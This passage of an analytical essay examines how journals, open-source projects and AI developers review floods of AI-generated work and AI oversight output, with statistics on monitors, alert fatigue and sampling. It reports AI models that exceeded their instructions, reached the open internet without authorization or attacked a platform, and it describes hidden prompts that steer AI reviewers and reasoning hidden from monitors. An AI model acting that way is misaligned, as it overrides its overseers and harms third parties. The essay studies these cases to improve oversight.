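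Only people can settle the first of Buzzard's questions. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote the statement so that it covered only zeros with a real part above 1. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be true and a computer would accept its proof, but the proof would not address the actual hypothesis.

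Alpöge could not have chosen a convenient wording for the main theorem, because other people had already written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced that wording. The release also proves a generalization to related functions, with its own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the statements, about twenty lines in total, and shows why small details matter. The statement about the related functions would have been false if it had covered real parts "of at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", because some of these functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0.

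So people had to study about twenty lines and the definitions behind them, and programs could check the rest. But KIberblick reported two days after the release that nobody understood the argument yet.

Few submissions to the institutions in this report could go through such a check. Nobody can write "this invention would have been obvious to a skilled engineer" as a formula whose proof a computer could verify. Even in a mathematical paper, the formal part may cover only some of what matters. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model how journals respond to papers that are easy to produce, and they used Lean to check some of their algebra. Lean can confirm that a result follows from their assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold for real journals.

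### Hidden instructions and shared mistakes

In mid-2025 readers discovered that some papers contained hidden instructions, placed there by their authors, telling AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments found such instructions could raise a paper's scores. An institution can look for hidden text by comparing a file's contents with what appears on the page.

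Other kinds of influence are harder to remove. Wang and colleagues tested two AI reviewers on real ICLR submissions. The reviewers favoured papers from prestigious institutions, marked down cautious wording, and gave way to confident replies that offered no evidence. Human referees also favour famous names, as the experiment with the Nobel laureate showed. But their biases differ and partly cancel out, whereas a conference that uses one model applies the same bias to every paper.

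A related problem is that a model will find fewer errors for reviewers if authors have already used it. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 errors and the model can find 64 of them, as in the AAAI test. If the authors correct those 64 before submitting, 36 remain, and the conference will find few of them by running the same model again. An equally good checker that missed errors independently of the first would find about 23 of the 36, leaving 13. No one has measured how many of the same errors author and reviewer models miss. The similarity of the AI criticisms in the *Nature* study suggests that even models from different companies miss some of the same ones.

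### When reviewers stop reading

Reviewers may also have AI read papers for them. Biswas and colleagues cite a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against the rules. If two of a paper's three referees submit the same model's opinion as their own, the editor will mistake that single opinion for independent agreement between two experts.

Reviewers who properly check what AI writes may save little time by using it. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT helped reviewers summarize papers and phrase their judgments but did not shorten the work overall, because they had to verify its output. This suggests that reviewers who save a lot of time with AI may be skipping the verification.

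ICLR avoided some of this risk in 2025 by having reviewers write their reviews before an AI tool suggested how to make vague comments more specific. In a randomized trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, the suggestions made reviews clearer and more informative, but they didn't reduce the number of reviews people had to write.

### Faster answers, more submissions

Faster review can attract more submissions, because delay deters authors much as a fee does. In the earlier example, publication was worth $10,000 more than trying the next journal, and a six-month wait cost the author $600. If the journal charges no fee, submitting is worthwhile only with at least a 6% chance of acceptance. If machines cut the wait to one month, the wait costs $100 and a 1% chance is enough.

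More accurate review discourages submissions, but it may not be enough to offset the effect of faster review. In the example used to explain Bergstrom and Gross's feedback loop, halving the reviewers' errors cut an average paper's chance of acceptance from 12% to 3%. That would stop the author from submitting if the wait were six months, but not if it were one month, and the journal would then still have to handle the paper. No one has measured how authors respond to faster AI-assisted review.

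How much machine checking helps also depends on the kind of submission. Bichler and Gopal distinguish flawed papers from papers that are valid but unimportant. A machine that checks validity can remove the flawed papers, but a person still has to deal with the unimportant ones. In their model, if a journal receives three unimportant papers for every flawed one, a small improvement in screening for importance is worth about three times as much as the same improvement in checking validity, before some adjustments. But the AAAI system did worst at judging importance.

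### Errors that are known and different

An institution that relies on a machine needs to know how often the machine misses real faults and how often it flags sound work. Bichler and Gopal cite a trial in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts (69%), but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If half of all drafts are flawed, a flag from such a referee raises the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 52%.

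The machine must also make different errors from the author. A proof checker meets this condition well because it applies the same fixed rules to every proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A language model reviewing a language model's paper may not, so the institution has to test it on papers that authors wrote and checked with AI. People can fully review a random sample of these papers before they see the machine's reports, and the institution can then compare their reviews with the reports. It would have to repeat the test when it or the authors change models, since a new model can make different mistakes.

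## Reviewing abundant AI-generated work: which methods carry over

When items take weeks to produce, most people finish only the ones they believe in. AI removes much of that restraint, so bad items can multiply while the number of good ones stays the same. Suppose review passes 80% of good items and 10% of bad ones.

| Items received | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | Good share of accepted items |
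|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good, 100 bad | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 100 good, 1,900 bad | 80 | 190 | 30% |

To bring the share of accepted items that are good back to 89%, reviewers would have to accept only one bad item in 190 instead of one in ten. A second, independent review of the 270 accepted items would raise that share to 77%, but it would also reject another 16 good items.

If readers learn that most accepted items are bad, acceptance is worth less, and people with good work have less reason to submit it. In Bichler and Gopal's model of journals, this can make a journal's credibility collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually.

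### Which signals still work?

An institution can avoid much of this trouble by telling good items from bad before full review. Most guess quality from visible features, such as polish or length, which are called screening signals. A signal works best when weak submitters find it hard to produce.

Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, according to research by Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) that Lawford cites. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to desk-reject. Editors could evidently still recognize many unwanted papers, but they had to look at each one first.

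Polished writing has become a misleading sign of a manuscript's quality. Achim cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), which found that manuscripts written without AI were more likely to be published when their writing was more sophisticated, while AI-assisted manuscripts were less likely to be. An editor who can't tell whether a manuscript was AI-assisted therefore doesn't know whether sophisticated writing is a good or bad sign. Researchers who adopted AI also produced 24–89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and background.

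Reviewers may still reward polished writing. In an experiment by Feld and colleagues (2024), economists rated working papers higher when the language had been edited. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a clear paper is easier to assess. Bichler and Gopal suggest putting the question about a paper's contribution first on review forms, so that reviewers base their decision on it.

Sound methods may not set a paper apart for long either. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies with code and data. In blinded comparisons, the studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty and significance.

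Agreement between papers also becomes weaker evidence when many of them copy the same AI's answer. In an example from Kuhle's model, 40% of the papers on a question copy the AI, and the rest are careful papers that are right 80% of the time. When the AI is wrong, only 48% of all papers are right, so the majority is wrong too. With these careful papers, the majority stays reliable only while fewer than 37.5% of papers copy the AI.

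### When weak work can imitate strong work

In Achim's model, reviewers can achieve less when a signal of quality is lost. Authors know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how much the paper attempts, and decides how deeply to review papers of each scope. Weaker authors could imitate stronger ones by attempting more, but the extra work deters them.

Suppose a journal gives its most valuable review only to papers with three additional analyses, and this review is worth $10,000 to a weak author. If each analysis costs $4,000, the weak author would have to spend $12,000 to imitate a strong one, which is more than the review is worth. If AI cuts the cost of each analysis to $1,000, imitation costs only $3,000. To deter the weak author again, the journal would have to require more than ten additional analyses instead of three, and reviewers would have to check them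 all.

The editor can also make imitation less attractive by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they merit and weak ones more. Either way, reviewers verify less knowledge per hour, so they volunteer fewer hours. Achim proves that past some threshold, making papers easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and may reduce it. This holds even if the editor makes the best possible choices and the number of authors stays the same. The decline can level off if the editor eventually stops trying to separate strong authors from weak ones.

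The result depends on three main conditions: the editor cannot observe quality directly, has to infer it from scope, and gets no help from AI in reviewing. If the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge in the model. The third condition is the least realistic, since AI reviewers already find many errors. Kuhle reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which readers check a wider range of authors only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Nobody has measured how close real journals are to Achim's threshold.

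### The methods compared

The table assumes that anyone can submit, that AI produces an item cheaply, and that an expert needs hours to judge it.

| Method | Condition that AI puts to the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | The sponsor loses something if the work is bad | Carries over if changed: sponsors vouch for each item |
| Submission fees | The fee deters weak work more than strong work | Carries over if changed: a deposit, or a fee that rises with scope |
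| Caps per person | One person cannot use many accounts, and authors can rank their own work | Carries over if changed: verified identities |
| Quick first look | Weakness is quick to see | Carries over if changed: ask for evidence and ignore polish |
| More reviewers and staff | Training keeps up with arrivals | Fails as the main remedy |
| Less time on each item | Extra errors do little harm | Fails |
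| Deciding a few cases for the many | The cases are alike | Carries over if changed: sample a source to learn how reliable it is |
| Reciprocal review | Submitters can judge the work | Fails if anyone can submit |
| Postponing review | Most items never matter, and waiting does little harm | Carries over |
| Lotteries | Reviewers have removed the unsound items, and entries are limited | Fails |
| AI as first reader | Its errors are known and differ from the author's | Carries over if changed: test it on work that authors checked with AI |
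| Formal proof checking | Experts have confirmed the statement | Carries over |

Two of the failures follow from the opening example. An institution facing 2,000 items instead of 200 would need ten times as many reviewers to give each item the same attention. If it hurried its existing reviewers instead, and they let through 20% of bad items rather than 10%, only 17% of accepted items would be good.

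Some of the other verdicts are predictions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, found little direct evidence of how people adapt after an institution introduces a new safeguard.

### Caps, fees and sponsors

If a cap allows K items per account and a new account costs c, the cap amounts to a fee of c/K per item. If accounts are free, people can get around the cap by opening more of them. arXiv's endorsement rule makes new accounts harder to get, because each one needs someone willing to endorse it. A cap improves the average item only if authors can pick out their best work, as Lawford's model assumes, and someone who has generated 50 papers without reading them cannot do that.

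Fees have to replace the deterrent that the work of writing used to provide. In Achim's model, a flat fee affects who submits but does nothing to stop weak authors among those who submit from imitating strong ones. A fee that rises with a paper's scope does discourage imitation, because it stays the same however easy papers become to produce. With two kinds of author and papers that are easy enough to produce, such a fee can lead to the same result as if the editor could see quality directly.

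A deposit is another way to make weak submitters pay more. Suppose an institution takes a $50 deposit per item and refunds it if the item passes review. Someone whose items pass 80% of the time loses an average of $10 per item, while someone whose items pass 10% of the time loses $45. Careful submitters would still lose money when reviewers wrongly rejected their work, and people who report a problem as a favour might not bother if it required a deposit.

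Sponsorship adds reviewing capacity if sponsors read what they vouch for. The Royal Society required a fellow to forward each paper, whereas arXiv endorses an author once. The Royal Society's rule suits AI-generated work better, because an author who was careful last year can now post far more papers than they could check. The institution would have to record whether the items each sponsor vouched for were sound, and withdraw the right to vouch from sponsors who are often wrong. It should also keep a small route open for newcomers who don't know anyone who could sponsor them.

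### Postponement, reciprocal review and lotteries

Postponing review should save more time with AI-generated work than it did with patents. If a model writes 2,000 proofs and researchers want to build on 20 of them, they can check those 20 and leave the rest. But AI can build new results on unchecked ones faster than people can check them. If a result relies on five others, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 77%. Users therefore need to see which unchecked results a new one relies on.

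Someone who has an AI write a proof may be unable to judge proofs, and under reciprocal review would probably have an AI write the review too. Some of the heaviest submitters may be companies that submit far more items than their staff could review in return. Reciprocal review can still work in a closed group of experts, even if they use AI to prepare their submissions.

A lottery would work badly in the opening example. If an agency drew 27 winners from the 270 items that passed, about 19 of the winners would be bad. Someone who had submitted all the bad items could expect to win about 19 places, while someone with a single good item that passed would have a 10% chance of winning. A strict cap on entries per person would prevent this, but only if the agency could verify identities.

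### Bug reports in open-source projects

Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse. Its maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which reported bugs are real and fix them. One such project is curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. It used to pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for reports of security vulnerabilities.

In 2025, the curl project received a record number of security reports, but 5% described a real vulnerability, down from a long-term rate of 15%, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The project tried submission forms, detection of AI-written text and rules based on reporters' reputations, but none of these worked well. In January 2026 it stopped paying for reports.

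The quality of the reports recovered, though their number did not fall. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Copilot or Culprit?* that about 16% were genuine vulnerabilities by April. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026, that reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. Together, these figures suggest that confirmed vulnerabilities rose roughly sixfold.

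Ending the reward may have driven away people who sent weak reports for money, but better AI tools probably explain more of the recovery. More than twenty other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were also receiving more security reports of decent quality.

Maintainers then had a different problem, because better filters don't help when the reports are correct. The release planned for 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Maintainers couldn't simply postpone the work, since an attacker might find the same flaw with the same tools.

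Stenberg (2026) announced that, from 26 October, people reporting low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in curl must post them on the project's public issue list. Only reports of high and critical vulnerabilities stay private. This lets more people help with the less severe flaws, but attackers can also read about them before they are fixed.

A public list should also reduce duplicate reports, because people can see what others have already found. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, said duplicates had made its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a Tom's Hardware article cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026).

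Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence on what to check in a first review. They studied 120,918 bug reports of all kinds, filed in 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share they could identify as involving AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. Half of the reports identified as involving AI contained nearly all the information maintainers need, compared with a third of the others. Yet maintainers were no more likely to confirm the AI-involved reports than other reports from the same project and quarter.

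The odds of confirmation did depend on what people had used AI for. They were 2.25 times as high if AI had helped to reproduce the bug, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.16 to 4.38. AI help with diagnosing the cause raised the odds by 42%. Help with writing the report made no clear difference.

This supports asking for evidence instead of polish, but someone still has to run the tests submitted as evidence. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated test cases meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5% of others. Completeness also remains useful, since complete reports had 59% better odds of confirmation than moderately complete ones. That figure covers all reports, most of which came from people working without AI.

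Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, after verifying the claims and taking responsibility for the follow-up. Maintainers had confirmed 37 and rejected two when the study appeared. This shows what submitters can achieve when they take responsibility for AI-generated reports, though ordinary users may not do as well, because experienced researchers chose and checked these.

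Caps would have done little here. The 3,000 AI-involved reports came from 2,316 accounts, or 1.3 each over nearly three years. Some people may have used several accounts, but most of the load probably came from many people who each sent one or two reports. The total number of bug reports also stayed roughly level, so most projects have not had a flood like curl's.

A batch from a single source is easier to handle because maintainers can learn how reliable the source is. In October 2025, curl's maintainers finished checking 809 possible problems reported by two AI tools, and about 15% were real (*Daniel's week*, October 17, 2025). A year later, the project enrolled in a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic and received 45 findings. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the results.

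| Maintainers' judgment | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something worth fixing. Only one was completely wrong, but its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described. Maintainers can use sampling to decide which source to read first, but they still need to check each proposed change to security code.

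### Hundreds of mathematical results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. They estimate, very roughly, that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month would not have protected mathematicians from OpenAI's 722 papers, because OpenAI published them on its own page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the limit does not apply. One person would need 30 years to post them all on arXiv.

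Machine checking helped much more. OpenAI said 300 of 719 manuscripts had their main result formalized in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of the other 419, the work would take 16,760 hours, or more than eight years for one person. Checking these papers would probably cost several times as much as producing them did.

Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. Together these are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because readers had barely started checking. By then nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems, which people have to check themselves. OpenAI says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all the results, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*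 (2026) reports. Specialists could therefore check a random sample of the unformalized proofs to estimate how many of the rest contain errors. They would still have to check any particular proof before relying on it.

OpenAI also acted as a sponsor. It left out more than nine tenths of the problems it had tried, put its name on the rest and corrected errors in public. If it had published an attempt at every problem, readers would have faced about ten times as many attempts, most of them without a solution. A company with a reputation to protect has much more reason to screen its results this way than an anonymous user of the same model does.

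Mathematicians mostly reviewed the results after the fact, starting with those that interested them. Some had unusually relevant knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized in the solutions to two very different problems a construction he had used in his own work.

The most celebrated paper proves in 199 pages that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's shared library, so outsiders could repeat the check quickly. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the theorem less than seven weeks later. Someone who had waited to read the paper would have lost little, unless its method turns out to be useful elsewhere.

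Another of the papers shows why users need to trace what a result relies on. It presents a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues noted that the proof depended on two new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed as of 10 October. An error in either result could invalidate the proof, even if its own 62 pages contained no errors.

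The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, rejects that complaint and, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), expects mathematicians to find many new uses for the ideas once they understand them. A proof checker cannot give them that understanding, so they have to read the work, but they can spread the reading over years and skip what doesn't interest them. The maintainers of curl are much less free to delay or skip reports, because a genuine vulnerability stays dangerous until they fix it.

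## Reviewing the outputs of AI oversight: which methods carry over

Unlike curl's maintainers, who receive security reports from outsiders, people who oversee AI systems mostly read material their own organization produced by watching and testing those systems. This oversight output includes alerts, transcripts, evaluation reports and, increasingly, safety research written by AI.

Alerts come from monitors, programs that flag suspicious behaviour. The monitor is typically another leading AI model that reviews an AI agent's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release. A transcript is the log of an agent's work on a task. It contains the instructions, the model's commentary, the tools it used and what they returned, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations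 by analysing transcripts*. An evaluation report summarizes many test runs.

People already read only a tiny part of what AI monitors flag. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, describes Anthropic's internal platform, where about 30,000 AI agents work at the same time. It reports that an automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts and that people read about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, one person working full time would need more than eight years to read all 100,000.

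### How oversight output differs from a submission

An inventor can appeal against a refusal, and a rejected author can complain or try another journal. But when a reviewer of AI output wrongly dismisses an alert, nobody is waiting for the answer, so nobody objects, and the mistake is discovered only if the harm is. In most of the institutions described earlier, the errors that stayed hidden were false rejections. In AI oversight they are false acceptances, where a reviewer or monitor treats something harmful as harmless, and these errors can also do the most damage.

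Serious items can be extremely rare. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company searched 481 million transcripts and found four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet without authorization, or about one in 120 million. One of the four dated from January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

The AI system under review writes part of the evidence. A patent examiner can compare an applicant's claims with earlier documents by other people, but a monitor often relies on the agent's own explanation of its actions. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it served as a monitor, and 51% when it could also read the monitored model's written reasoning.

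Written reasoning may also leave out more than it used to. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved one that would take about 40 (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that AI systems might become harder to oversee. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

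Anthropic has the same concern about its own models, so its researchers are turning to monitors that inspect a model's internal activity (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs some of these monitors in production but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, and ten of them show serious harm. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

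| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 |

Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, nine of them real. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 168 hours, or about a month of one person's work. A perfect catch rate would add only one real alert. Halving the false alarm rate would save reviewers about 83 hours, but if the developer did this by making the monitor less sensitive, the monitor would probably miss some of the nine real cases.

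The same monitor would produce about 481,000 false alerts from the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. To keep false alerts to 1,000, it could flag only one in every 481,000 harmless transcripts.

A monitor's catch rate covers only part of the process. If the steps fail independently and people choose which alerts to read at random,

chance of catching a harmful transcript = share of activity monitored × monitor's catch rate × share of alerts read × reader's catch rate.

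If monitors cover 95% of activity and flag 90% of the harmful transcripts in it, and people read half of the alerts and recognize 80% of the real ones they read, the chance that a person catches a given harmful transcript is only 34%. Reading all the alerts would double that chance.

The first factor is easy to overlook because reviewers get no alerts from a monitor that is switched off, and this can look like good news. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for bioweapon misuse were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether monitors cover every place the company uses its models internally.

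### Alert fatigue

The last factor, the reader's catch rate, can fall as people read more alerts. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

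Anthropic then tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers (Vonk, 2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*). Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did so after 50 or more requests.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked six that it let through, so using both would have stopped 943. The tired testers therefore added almost nothing to the automatic check, at least for commands this obviously dangerous.

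The trial probably understates how well dedicated reviewers would do, because the testers were trying to finish a programming task, while dedicated reviewers would be looking for problems. Anthropic also ran the test to support a change to its own product, and the testers had nothing personal at risk. But the decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because alert reviewers also see long runs of harmless items. In the example, they would read about 111 false alerts for every real one.

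People read carefully when decisions come up less often and each one covers more. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks, but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. This suggests combining the alerts about one agent's task into a single decision, with enough context for the reviewer to make it.

Planted cases could help too. If a supervisor adds 50 known harmful transcripts to the 1,009 alerts, the share of harmful transcripts rises from 0.9% to 5.6%. The extra reading takes about eight hours. The supervisor also learns how often each reader misses a harmful transcript, which is nearly impossible to measure from only nine real cases. However, readers may learn to recognize planted cases if they differ from genuine ones.

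### What a clean random sample proves

A developer could ignore the alerts and read transcripts at random. If a fraction p of transcripts is harmful, a random sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a reviewer therefore needs a clean sample of about

n = 3 / p.

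| Rate to rule out | Clean transcripts needed | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person 25 years. In the example, where ten transcripts in a million are harmful, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Finding no harmful transcripts in such a sample is good evidence that harm isn't routine, but almost no evidence against harm this rare.

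The 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic would support an even weaker conclusion. If they were a random sample of the 100,000 flagged ones and all were harmless, as many as 6,000 of the flagged transcripts could still be harmful. If reviewers instead picked the 50 that looked most alarming, they were more likely to find a problem but could not use the result to estimate how many remained in the rest.

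Testing a monitor with planted cases takes much less work than reading 300,000 real transcripts. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful transcripts that researchers have added, its true catch rate for transcripts of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. But this result is little evidence of how well it catches kinds of harm that the researchers did not think of, so a developer still needs people to read some unflagged transcripts.

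### Verdicts for oversight output

Submission fees and sponsors have no obvious place here, because there is no submitter to charge or vouch for. Reciprocal review also fails, because AI agents can judge one another but that does not add human reviewers. The table covers methods an overseer could use.

| Method | Use in oversight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Staff screening | Junior readers dismiss obvious false alarms | Carries over if changed: test readers with planted cases |
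| Quick first look | A fast check decides what gets full review | Carries over if changed: check actions separately from explanations |
| Deciding a few cases for the many | One finding settles a group of alerts | Carries over if changed: group by a known cause |
| Random sampling | Reviewers estimate how common a fault is | Carries over for common faults, fails for rare ones |
| Postponing review | Logs stay unread until somebody reports harm | Carries over for finished work that people can undo, fails for dangerous actions |
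| Lotteries | A draw decides which transcripts people read | Carries over if changed: use it alongside monitors |
| Quotas | A limit keeps alerts within reviewer capacity | Carries over if changed: limit the agents as well as the alerts |

### Screening by staff and by machines

Junior staff could screen alerts much as staff attorneys screen appeals. Suppose they spend three minutes on each of the 1,009 alerts, about 50 hours in total, and dismiss 90% of the false ones. Specialists then read about 109 alerts, which takes 18 hours instead of 168. But a junior reader who wrongly dismisses one real alert loses a ninth of the real problems the monitor found, and no one will point out the mistake, as a losing party in court would. As in the appeals courts, junior readers must also feel free to pass doubtful cases to the specialists.

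AI can do the first review more cheaply. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds, give it a priority score for human review and explain the assessment in a sentence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. That would mean 10,000 false alerts per million harmless conversations, so the priority score matters as much as the flag. The comparison also leaves out any harm that both methods miss.

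Claude's self-assessments are meant to detect misuse by the user. The developer has more reason to use a separate judge when assessing Claude's own conduct. The automatic check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's reasoning, so that Claude cannot talk it into a bad decision, as Vonk explains. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviews only the flagged actions and cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%.

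The second stage saves a lot of work, but dangerous actions still get through. Anthropic also ran the full check on 52 real cases in which a model had exceeded its instructions, and the check let about nine (17%) through. In most of these, it detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People may judge such consent better, especially if they know the project.

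The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that reading an agent's explanation can make a monitor worse, though an explanation sometimes contains an open admission. A developer could run two checks, one with the explanation and one without, and raise an alert if either finds a problem. At the measured miss rates of 19% and 51%, the two checks together would miss about 10% of violations if their misses were independent, and 19% if their misses overlapped completely. Either way, reviewers would get the false alarms from both checks.

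### Grouping alerts by cause

Many false alerts are alike. Suppose 160 alerts come from agents deleting files, and a reviewer reads a random 50 and finds all 50 harmless. The reviewer still cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that seven of the other 110 are harmful, which would be most of the nine real alerts in the example.

A sample of mass damages claims can estimate the average award well, because one unusual claim in a hundred hardly changes the average. The main difference in AI oversight is that the overseer is looking for the unusual case. Grouping alerts is safe only if someone knows why they occur and can check that the cause is present in each one. For example, if a nightly clean-up program always deletes the same temporary folder, a simple rule can dismiss alerts about that folder and keep all the others.

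Knowing what caused one harmful incident also helps reviewers find others. All four incidents that Anthropic found took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Stan reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a mistake in the setup had connected them. Once reviewers trace an incident to such a mistake, it makes sense to check every other test from that partner before returning to the rest of the material.

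### When reading can wait

Most transcripts will never matter, which is a reason to keep them and read only those connected to a reported problem. This works only if the logs are complete and someone notices the harm. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor. Hugging Face had the skill and motive to detect an attack, but many people harmed by an AI system would not know that one was involved.

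An alert about an agent that is still working cannot wait in the same way. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming, including real-time monitoring of tests. Developers can sometimes give reviewers more time by pausing the agent until someone has read the alert, but if there are many false alarms, this also stops a lot of useful work.

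Reviewers who handle urgent alerts need spare time. By the simple queue formula, if a reviewer can decide six alerts an hour and three arrive per hour, each alert takes an average of 20 minutes to clear, including the wait. If five arrive per hour, the average rises to an hour, and a fast agent can do a great deal in that time.

### Lotteries and quotas

An overseer should never approve a suspicious transcript at random, but can choose at random which transcripts people read. If reviewers have time for 100, they might read the 80 that the monitor rates most serious and a random 20 from the rest. They may then find problems that the monitor misses, and an agent cannot predict which of its transcripts someone will read.

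Reading a random sample of transcripts is much more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single act. If people read 1% of transcripts and recognize misconduct whenever they see it, an agent that misbehaves in one transcript has a 1% chance of being caught, while one that misbehaves in 300 has a 95% chance.

Quotas suit AI oversight better than they suit patents or papers in one respect, because an AI company decides how many agents to run, while a patent office cannot limit how much people invent. A reviewer who reads 40 alerts a day can cover about 40,000 transcripts at the false alarm rate in the example. A company could therefore tie the number of transcripts its agents produce to the number of reviewers it employs, or to measured reductions in false alarms. But it would have a strong incentive to exceed the limit, since each additional agent is useful immediately and the unread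 alerts may turn out to be harmless, so an outside body would probably have to check the figures.

Limiting only the number of alerts each monitor sends is riskier. If each of ten monitors may send reviewers ten alerts a day, those watching quiet systems will use up their quotas on trivial alerts, while a monitor that detects a real incident has to hold some back. Quotas for authors have the same weakness in Lawford's model. A common threshold for seriousness avoids this problem, provided that a given score indicates the same level of seriousness on every monitor.

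### Evaluation reports and AI-written research

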